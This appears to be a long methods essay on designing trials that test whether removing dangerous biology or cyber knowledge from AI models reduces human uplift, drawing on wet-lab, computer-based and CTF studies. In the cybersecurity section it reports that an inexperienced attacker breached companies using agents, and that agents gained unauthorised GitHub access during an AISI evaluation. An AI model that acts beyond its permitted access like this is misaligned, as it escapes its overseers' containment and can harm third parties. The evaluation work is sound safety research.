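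It would be a mistake to set the margin for removal by the standard method from drug trials, which takes a fraction of the effect that the established drug had in earlier studies. *Single-stage, three-arm, adaptive test strategies for non-inferiority trials with an unstable reference* uses half in its examples. If earlier trials had found a total uplift of 25 points, half of it would be 12.5 points, and an off version that raised success from 20% to 32% would pass. Worse, the method sets a wider margin for more dangerous models. If an on version had a total uplift of 60 points, the margin for its off version would be 30.

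A better starting point is the harm that extra successes could cause, which depends heavily on the task's place in a longer process. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each as hard as the task in the example, and success at one step does not affect the chances at the next. Raising the success rate from 20% to 24% at every step multiplies the chance of completing all five by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. An increase that sounds negligible on a single task can therefore matter for the whole attack. The steps of a real attack are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but the people setting a margin should at least know whether it applies to one step or to the whole process.

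Whoever will rely on the result, such as a regulator or the committee that decides on a release, should set the margin with advice from specialists in the threat. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested consulting stakeholders about the threshold of interest, and asking decision-makers before a study what its results would imply for the real world. The developer should not set the margin alone, because a wide one makes its model easier to release. The people running the trial also have a conflict of interest, since a wide margin needs fewer participants. If they can recruit only enough participants to test a margin of 10 points and those relying on the result want 5, they should say that the trial is too small.

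### Percentage points or ratios

Users can state a margin as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio of success rates. The two can lead to different conclusions about the same result, especially when few people succeed with search alone. Suppose one group of users chooses a margin of 5 points and another chooses a ratio of 1.5. Ignoring chance variation, they would judge three possible results as follows.

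| Search only | Off version | Difference | Ratio | 5-point margin | Ratio margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | Pass | Fail |
| 20% | 24% | 4 points | 1.2 | Pass | Pass |
| 60% | 66% | 6 points | 1.1 | Fail | Pass |

The first row is the worrying one because the off version has made success four times as likely on a task that almost nobody could do before, yet it still passes under the 5-point margin.

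In real results too, the difference and the ratio can rank uplift differently. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that access to models raised novices' average score from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens. The gain was larger on the human pathogens test in percentage points (31 against 23), but larger on the virology test as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0).

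Their headline figure of 4.16 needs some care for the same reason. It is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not of success rates. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, or about 12 percentage points higher.

Ratios become unstable when almost nobody succeeds. In the internet group of Hong and colleagues' trial, 5 of 76 people finished the core tasks, so a ratio margin of 1.5 would have allowed an off version a success rate of up to 9.9%. If two fewer people had finished, the limit would have been 5.9%. If nobody had finished, the ratio would be undefined.

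For a dangerous task with a low base rate, the cautious choice is to require the off version to pass both margins. The trial should report the three success rates in any case, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they prefer.

### When the off version makes people worse

Residual uplift can be negative. Suppose 14% of people with the off version succeed, compared with 20% of people with search only. The residual uplift is then −6 points, the removal effect is 31 points and the share removed is 124%.

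This could easily happen if the off version fills the gaps in its knowledge with confident mistakes, as the GRAM model did when it replaced the alien in a children's story with robots. People often miss such mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who used models and reported complete confidence in their answers averaged only about 45%. On one long virology task, people with models scored slightly below people without them (0.534 against 0.582), though the difference could be due to chance, and everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start.

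Some would welcome a negative residual. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible wrong answer can deter misuse better than a refusal. A refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere, they argue, while a wrong answer can make the user more confident in an approach that will fail. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because their trial compared people with and without models and did not randomly assign people to receive refusals or wrong answers.

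I would not count on it as a safeguard, and neither should a developer.

An attacker who notices that the model is unreliable can go back to the search engine, and the residual uplift then returns to about zero. Trial participants may persist with a bad assistant for longer than an attacker would, because the researchers gave it to them to use. Students and vaccine researchers who ask the same model honest questions get the same wrong answers.

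A negative average can also hide people whom the off version helped. If the off version misleads many participants on one task but gives a few of them real help on another, the losses can outweigh the gains, and the average will fall below any margin. Designers should therefore check the residual uplift on each task against the margin, so that a loss on one task can't offset a gain on another.

They should also cap the share removed at 100%. An attacker who is free to ignore the off version can still succeed 20% of the time with search, so removal can reliably take away at most the 25 points that the on version added. The other 6 points in the removal effect come from misleading people, and they should report those points separately as a harm to the model's legitimate users.

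## Choosing biology tasks and learning from past trials

Past biology trials found large uplift on computer-based problems and little, if any, in the laboratory. A designer who picks a task that the complete model doesn't help people with could therefore wrongly conclude that removal makes no difference.

### Plans, problems and laboratory work

In a written planning task, people describe how they would carry out a long process and experts grade the result. Anthropic used this kind of task in its 2025 trial on acquiring a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, the participants came from two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Planning tasks can include stages that would be unsafe or illegal to perform, and they test whether people can find information, put it in order and notice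 gaps. But they don't test whether the plan would work, and a long, fluent answer may impress a grader more than it should.

Computer-based problems test knowledge and reasoning, and researchers can check the answers. A participant might have to work out why an experiment failed or write code to solve a design problem. Most of these problems are short enough for each person to attempt many, so a trial can easily mix target and control tasks.

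Laboratory work also tests manual skill and tacit knowledge. People learn tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like, through practice and find it hard to write down. For safety, participants work with harmless materials. Hong and colleagues also chose unrelated materials for each task so that the tasks did not form a single process. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, puts safety first among its rules for choosing a task, requiring that no plausible novice mistake could create a hazard.

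Harmless stand-ins such as growing cells and assembling DNA are poorly suited to testing removal, because a well-made off version should still be able to help with these routine techniques. A trial that used only such tasks would consist almost entirely of control tasks. If developers have removed a whole subject, as GRAM does with virology, the off version has also lost the harmless part of that subject, so designers can use tasks with harmless viruses. If the removal is narrower, developers could apply the same method to a harmless specialism and run the trial on that, much as Roland and colleagues used the programming language Lisp to stand in for specialised code. This would test the removal method, but not the particular model that a developer wants to release.

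### What novices managed in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. Of its 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

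The trial had five tasks. Cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Participants also practised micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid) and measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The success rates below come from a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit behind the trial. The milestones, which counted as partial success, come from the paper.

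| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 64% | 75% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

Four people with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few completions, the result is consistent with a success rate for the model group anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to more than two and a half times it.

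Cell culture gave the clearest sign of uplift. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without. This gap was statistically significant and wider than in the whole trial, but it should be interpreted with some caution because having a model might affect who keeps coming.

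Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold improvement by combining all five tasks in one statistical analysis. The range around that estimate (0.74 to 2.62) makes a very large benefit unlikely, but the models may have had no effect.

The researchers also recorded how far each person got. They tracked 22 steps, excluding micropipetting, and on 21 of them the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, probably because the three core tasks have 17 steps in total.) These counts overstate the evidence, because someone who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so one early advantage can affect several steps. When the researchers analysed each task separately, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further.

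The milestones were less informative. In the model group, 18% of people fully succeeded at virus production but only 13% reached its milestone, so some people must have succeeded without reaching the milestone. The two criteria measured different things, and the researchers had also lowered the threshold for full success after the study, though before they knew who was in which group.

The model group sent an average of 23 prompts per person a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not measurably more successful at cell culture. For cloning, the model group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Between the second week and the eighth, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

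Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between these results and the models' high benchmark scores. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have lacked the skill to use the models well, even after four hours of training. The researchers add that video may teach a physical technique better than text does, which would fit both groups' preference for YouTube.

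The result of a removal trial depends on which of these explanations is right. If novices cannot use specialist answers, they will do equally well with the on and off versions, and the trial will find no removal effect however thorough the removal was. If they only need more practice with models, the same trial could find an effect a year later.

The Los Alamos pilot used an easier task. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and five had both the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group completed all three days. Those who failed tried again, which brought the totals to three and four. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the internet group, but its table shows two, which matches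 the total of three.) Tests found the protein in samples from two people in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group.

The difference between the groups is therefore one or two people, depending on what counts as success. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistically significant results. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

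Watching people work revealed problems that a success rate would not have shown. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, volunteers repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Changing to o1 seemed to solve this, but people complained that its long replies slowed them down. In a removal trial, both versions could make mistakes like these, which would reduce the on version's uplift, and therefore the removal effect, for reasons unrelated to the removed knowledge.

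The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description, because people vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. Their notes on the red button support close observation. But observation alone cannot show that residual uplift is below a margin, which a removal trial has to show.

### What novices managed at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of novices on eight sets of problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to design and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the two sets of longer tasks, usually one task each, either with models or without.

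People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The largest gap was on a coding task, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without.

The results on six of the eight sets come from only ten people. Each worked under both conditions, so differences in ability largely cancel out, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which most novices would not have.

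Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and on three of them novices with models beat experts who had the internet but no model. The experts scored 22.2% on the virology test, 5.5 points below the novices, and 31.0% on the human pathogens test, 10.3 points below. In molecular biology the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

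Models working alone beat novices who were using them by a wide margin on some question sets. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models alone scored 60.5% and the novices with models scored 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with short answers, where people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this shows the value of going back and forth with a model on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so these problems may explain part of the people's advantage.

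To see how models helped, the researchers had language models classify the participants' written explanations. By this measure, the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points with access to models, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a range from 6 to 67 points. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, followed by finding information. If the uplift does come from correcting errors, finding a fault in a failed experiment would make a good target task.

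The two large studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so weaker models are unlikely to explain the poor laboratory results. The difference in tasks probably explains more, because a correct answer is enough to complete a computer task, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the steps.

### Novices or experts

All three of these studies recruited novices, and there is a real dispute about whether novices are the right people to test.

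The best argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. In the United States, they outnumber biologists with doctorates by more than a thousand to one. If members of both groups were equally likely to attempt an attack, novices would account for about as many successful attacks even if each novice were a thousand times less likely to succeed. A model that raised a novice's chance of success even slightly could add a lot to the total risk.

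People who prefer to test experts reply that trials with novices would reveal the danger too late. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they will benefit from a stronger model before novices do. By the time novices can complete difficult laboratory work with a model's help, models may have been helping trained people overcome specific obstacles for years. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

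However, experts who could already carry out an attack have less to gain from a model. They are also harder to recruit, and they differ from one another much more than novices do. For example, a virologist and a cell biologist with equally long careers may need entirely different help.

The existing trials do not settle whether biology experience changes how much a model helps. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, but they also had a more compliant model. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but all their participants were near-beginners, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

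Anthropic has run several trials to see how much its models help expert biologists. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers one trial on virology protocols and another on creative biology. For Claude Mythos Preview, it ran a virology protocol trial and a trial built around a catastrophic biological scenario. *RSP Evaluations* reports that people in the virology trial averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6, compared with 5.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. This difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that each new model will bring more uplift.

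Nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Yet Mythos Preview on its own scored 0.574 on a virology test where the expert baseline was 0.221. If Anthropic had counted only complete protocols, every group would have scored zero, hiding the differences between the models.

Anthropic's conclusions now depend on who is using the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considered the uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop a weapon, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already had expertise. It was more worried about Claude Mythos 5, which it treats as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but calls this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier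 models. It also thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, explains why expert participants have become more important. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. The open question is whether a model can replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work, which trials with novices cannot answer. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants and to develop new ones with outside organisations.

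The best participants for a removal trial may be people between novices and specialists, such as biologists trained in a field next to the removed one. Virologists already know much of what a virology removal takes away, so they may do nearly as well with the off version. Complete novices may fail for lack of manual skill whichever version they have. A cell biologist can handle the equipment and judge many of a model's answers but lacks the specialist knowledge, so a removal effect, if there is one, is easier to detect. Testing cell biologists does not show how much the off version helps a novice, so the trial also needs novices if the margin is about them.

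### Tasks that can show a removal effect

Designers should avoid tasks that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone passes. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few people completed the core sequence that a model with the capability removed could hardly have lowered the rate. But 78% succeeded at micropipetting with the internet alone, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 22 percentage points.

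The Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, but this is sensible only if a fair number of people can complete it with AI. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished the core sequence, so it met their condition, but it still could not show whether the models helped. Designers should therefore try each task before the main trial, both on people with search only and on people with the on version. A difference like the one in the invented example, 20% with search only and 45% with the on version, would leave room for the off version's result to fall anywhere between.

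The people in that pilot need to resemble the trial's participants. Hong and colleagues had assumed from their own pilot work that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning, but 18% did.

If a task is too easy, the Los Alamos researchers suggest shortening the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples. Shortening the time makes a task harder for everyone, whatever they know. Mislabelling a sample is therefore a better way to test removal if people need the removed knowledge to notice that something is wrong.

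Scoring intermediate steps helps when few people finish. Designers should define the steps before the trial and check that each one leads to the next, which the virus production milestone did not. They should also let people continue after a failure, for instance with a ready-made sample for the next step. The Los Alamos researchers call this segmentation. Hong and colleagues let people attempt virus production only after they succeeded at cell culture, so their virus production figures partly reflect people's ability to grow cells.

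Scoring each step of a laboratory task separately can also distinguish knowledge from manual skill. In a trial of a model without cloning knowledge, choosing the right materials would be a target step and handling the samples carefully would be a control step. If people with the off version chose worse materials but handled the samples just as well, the removal would have had the intended effect, which a single pass-or-fail result for the whole task could not show.

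The hardest requirement to meet is that people should fail the task mainly because they lack the removed knowledge. Designers can test this in a pilot by giving some participants a correct written answer to a harmless task. Suppose 20% succeed with search alone and 25% succeed with the answer. The answer adds only about 5 percentage points, so removing that information from a model is unlikely to lower the success rate by much more, although a model might help a little more than a written answer by responding to questions along the way. If 60% succeed with the answer, lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, and the task is a good candidate.

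The materials that participants receive can spoil a removal trial. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models did not help on the long virology task because participants could find the right method by reading a paper they had been given, instead of having to search for it. In a removal trial, the same paper would give participants using the off version the knowledge that had been removed from it. Designers should therefore check the instructions, the background reading and even the labels on the materials for the removed knowledge.

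## Choosing cybersecurity tasks when agents can act alone

In a laboratory, a novice still has to carry out the steps a model suggests. Cybersecurity work happens entirely on a computer, so an agent (a model that can run commands and react to their output) may be able to finish the task after a single instruction. A trial then has to separate the person's contribution from the model's, as well as measure how much capability the removal took away.

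### Challenges and simulated networks

The most common task is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. Its author builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. A computer can check the submitted string, so the trial needs no graders, and a fluent but useless answer gets no credit. Researchers also don't need a harmless substitute for the real skill, as they do in biology, because breaking into a practice machine hurts nobody.

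Competitions usually offer a set of separate challenges worth different amounts. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, give the formula from a competition they run for teams using language models:

Solve score = 100 × (total weight of the challenges solved) ÷ (total weight of all the challenges)

A team that solves a 300-point and a 500-point challenge from a set worth 1,600 points scores 50%. But a participant who stops one step short of a flag gets no points for that challenge. Splitting a long challenge into a series of questions, each with its own answer, allows partial credit.

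Tasks on simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built two of these ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The corporate network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Researchers can score an attempt by the number of steps completed, but 16 of the 32 steps are not necessarily half the work. As in laboratory trials, researchers can also start some attempts partway through so that people who get stuck early still try the later steps.

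Both settings are easier than a real operation. A CTF challenge always has a way in and contains little that is irrelevant. A simulated network requires more planning, but its machines are usually passive, so nobody notices the intruder and responds. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that attacks by language models on actively defended networks needed more research. A success rate from either setting measures how often people succeed against an undefended practice system, and whoever sets the margin should not treat it as the chance of breaching a real organisation.

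### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND ran a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned it because little was known about how much AI helps attackers below expert level. The 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Three of the tasks were chains that together made up a complete attack. RAND randomly gave half the participants AI tools, and the other half served as controls. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used as chatbots. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

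RAND found generally insignificant uplift in completing the three chains at every skill level. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the results for those chains could not have shown much uplift even if the models had helped. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

A trial like this can only estimate gaps of that size very imprecisely. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and 48% of those with AI finished the chain against 30% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap would be about −3 to 39 points. If the technical groups were the same size, the 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. RAND suggests that AI may be narrowing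 differences in skill, as other studies have found, but describes the evidence as limited.

The results on speed are weaker. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Both figures also cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some slow novices to finish who would otherwise have failed, their times count only in the AI group, which undoes part of the benefit of random assignment.

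Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than they improved performance at every stage. An off version might explain basic concepts and encourage beginners just as well. A trial could then find substantial uplift on the early questions but almost no removal effect, so it should report results for each question separately.

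Safeguards also reduced the help people received. Half of those with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. A removal trial should have ruled out this effect with its check on refusals.

### The same challenges with agents

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND reported that AI had made such attacks much more widely accessible. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

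| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with chatbots | Agents, with minimal human oversight |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Eight hours for the harder challenges | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agents solved all of them |
| Random assignment | Yes | No |

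The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to work around unresponsive processes. Model usage for the whole set cost less than $20.

The two studies are compatible, since the trial measured how much a chatbot improved people's performance and the follow-up tested whether a newer agent could do the work itself. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to these capabilities. This is a plausible inference, but they recruited no novices to test it. They also changed both the model and the way of using it, so their results can't show which change mattered more.

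Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that attackers need less skill than they used to. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that an inexperienced attacker had breached 14 companies with agents doing most of the work, though he left serious gaps in his own security. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. These figures don't measure uplift, because Anthropic could study only attackers it had caught and had no comparable group working without AI. But they do make a trial limited to chatbots look out of date, and participants in a removal trial should have an agent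 if attackers would have one.

The follow-up also changes which tasks are useful. RAND's harder chains, which almost everyone failed, could now show a large removal effect, provided the on version is strong enough. AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. Designers could therefore start from an open model of roughly the required strength, though they would still have to make both versions from it.

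### How people help and hinder a model

One live competition gives a better idea of what the person contributes, because people and agents used the same models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 people who took part in a 24-hour event at a university. The event had 17 new challenges, so nobody could look up published solutions. Participants had an assistant that offered three Claude models, and 38 of them left conversation logs totalling 2,299 messages.

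Before the event, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction like "solve this". People typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The challenge designer reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were doing little more than passing commands and results between the model and the computer.

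Some people got much more from the assistant than others. Those with more experience using AI for security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. Some beginners repeatedly asked for a complete solution, hoping the next answer would be right, but this rarely worked. One participant with no background in any of the subjects instead asked the assistant to explain what they didn't understand, used the answers in later requests, and solved several challenges. Tang and colleagues didn't assign people to these approaches, so other differences between participants may explain part of the gap.

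The researchers also ran four agents with each of the three models on the same challenges. The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Most people therefore got less out of the models than an agent could. The comparison is not exact, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a separate budget for each.

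Skilled people could still improve the best agent's score. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, watched it work, and stepped in when it got stuck. They solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. In one case the agent kept trying to open a program that needed a screen, which its computer lacked, until a person told it to examine the code instead. This is only thin evidence that a little guidance can help, because the developers knew their own agent well and the researchers did not report whether another attempt without help would have solved the same challenges.

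Teams in larger competitions choose whether to use AI, so comparing their results does not estimate uplift or settle how much people add. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers an event with 958 human teams and 120 teams using agents under human oversight. The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges fell from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more than the best AI team. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, also reports that teams with AI were faster but a top human team solved more challenges.

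### Running both versions alone

A removal trial with agents needs two more conditions, in which the on version and the off version each work alone. Zhang and colleagues set a precedent in biology by testing models alone on the same problems as their novices. The five conditions might turn out as follows in an invented cybersecurity trial.

| Condition | Target tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Search only | 15% |
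| Person with the off version | 25% |
| Off version alone | 18% |
| Person with the on version | 70% |
| On version alone | 75% |

The removal effect is 45 percentage points when people work with the agents and 57 points when the agents act alone. The effect is smaller with people because they slightly lowered the on version's score and raised the off version's by 7 points, perhaps by finding some of the missing knowledge online. Testing only the agents would therefore overestimate how much help the removal takes away from a human attacker.

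The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the off version solved 30% of the tasks alone, but people using it solved only 25% because they kept interrupting it. The residual uplift with people would be 10 points over search, but an attacker could get 15 points by letting the agent work alone. If the margin were 12 points, the trial would pass a model that ought to fail. It is safer to require both the uplift with people and the uplift from the agent alone to fall below the margin.

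If people add almost nothing to what either version of the model can do alone, testing the agents without them would give most of the trial's result. A full human trial would then be harder to justify on those tasks, but researchers can only find out whether people add anything by including them at least once. Skilled operators may also improve the results on tasks where novices don't.

The agent-alone conditions are cheap by comparison. At the price Sperisen and colleagues paid, 50 runs through RAND's whole set would cost less than $1,000. More runs make the result for those tasks more precise, but they don't make the tasks more representative of real attacks.

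Several details can make the comparison unfair:

- **The agent software.** Tang and colleagues ran a strong model, Sonnet 4.5, and a weak one, Haiku 3.5, in the same four agents. In the best agent, the strong model solved 12 of the 17 challenges and the weak one solved 3. In an agent called Cybench, they solved 3 and 1. Poor software can therefore shrink a large difference between models to almost nothing, and it could do the same to a removal effect. Both versions need the same good software, which people in the trial should use too.

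- **Computing budget.** AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% on its simulated networks, without any technical skill from the operator. If people can let an agent run longer than it runs alone, the extra computing will look like a human contribution.

- **Attempts.** An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The trial should count attempts in the same way for people and agents, or report the result for a single attempt.

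- **Human intervention.** The lone agent should receive the task description that participants see and one plain instruction, written in advance. Researchers also need a rule for restarting a stalled process, since a helpful hint at that point would turn the run into a human-assisted one.

- **Leftover progress.** Sperisen and colleagues saw one model benefit from work that a different model had already done on a target system. Researchers therefore have to restore every practice system to its original state before the next attempt. Otherwise an off version could succeed by following the on version's tracks.

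The on version also needs strict containment, because an agent that can complete the tasks may also be able to attack something outside them. In August 2026, AISI disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, during its evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Inside AI Policy, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Containment complicates the comparison with people, who keep their search engine. If the lone agent cannot search, it will score lower for a reason unrelated to the person's skill. One solution is to give both the agent and the person a search tool that returns pages but lets the agent do nothing else on the internet.

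### Recording who did each step

A flag shows that a person or a model solved the challenge, but it is no longer good evidence of the submitter's own skill. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that language models can now reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges in several of the main categories, although they still cannot reliably solve some narrower types.

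Xi and colleagues dealt with this by requiring teams to submit complete conversations or records of what their agents did. A correct flag earned no points if the submission didn't show the work that led to it. The competition distinguished people directing a model, agents working autonomously, and a mixture of the two. A trial can use the same three categories for individual steps, because someone may direct the first half of a task and leave the rest to an agent.

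For each step, the record should show who proposed it, who carried it out, who noticed any error and who decided to change course. It should list approval separately. In one of AISI's security tests, a researcher approved every action a coding agent took and pursued the most promising leads by hand. These are very different contributions, and many people seem to approve commands without thinking about them, judging by the logs from the university competition.

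The record should also include the kind of help the person gave. Someone using the off version might look up a missing piece of security knowledge and paste it in, or might tell the agent to stop repeating itself. Only supplying the knowledge makes up for the removed capability. If most of the help is of this kind, people can easily replace what was removed.

Such records can't prove that a step depended on the person, because the agent might have corrected its own mistake a minute later. The agent-alone runs provide stronger evidence, and the records help explain the difference. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one student with no hacking experience, who also co-wrote the paper, through months of work with an agent. Her notes describe how the agent gave her structure and an overview at the start, but one person's progress isn't enough to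 estimate uplift.

### Programming and defence as control tasks

Much of what an agent does in a CTF challenge is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and writing, running and debugging short programs. In the university competition, agents did best on challenges they could reduce to writing and running code. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, solved 11 of the 17 challenges with Sonnet 4.5, while the two agents designed for CTF challenges solved 7 and 3 with the same model. Claude Code did better partly because it could install the tools it needed, but the result still shows how much general software skills help in security work.

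Because security knowledge is entangled with programming skill, removing it may also make the model worse at programming. Programming tasks can reveal this and are easy to match to the target tasks. They can use the same agent, the same time limit and a similar amount of code, and automatic tests can score them as objectively as a flag scores a security task.

Defensive tasks show whether the removal has harmed users it was not meant to affect. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, analysed a 10-month trial in which 45 security analysts asked a model more than 3,000 questions. Most concerned routine work, such as interpreting technical data and editing text. Tasks based on such questions make good controls because they come from the same field but need little knowledge of how to attack a system.

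Some defensive work requires the removed skill. Defenders look for weaknesses in their own software so they can fix them, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is exploring frontier models for cyber defence. A model that can no longer find weaknesses will be worse at this work, however precise the removal was. The trial can include such tasks to measure how much the removal hinders defenders, but it should not count them as controls.

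| Type of task | Role in the trial | Meaning of a large drop with the off version |
|---|---|---|
| Programming with automatic tests | Control, far from the removed skill | The model is worse at coding in general |
| Interpreting logs, applying a documented fix | Control, near the removed skill | The removal took useful neighbouring knowledge |
| Finding weaknesses in one's own software | Separate measure of cost to defenders | Defenders lose help along with attackers |

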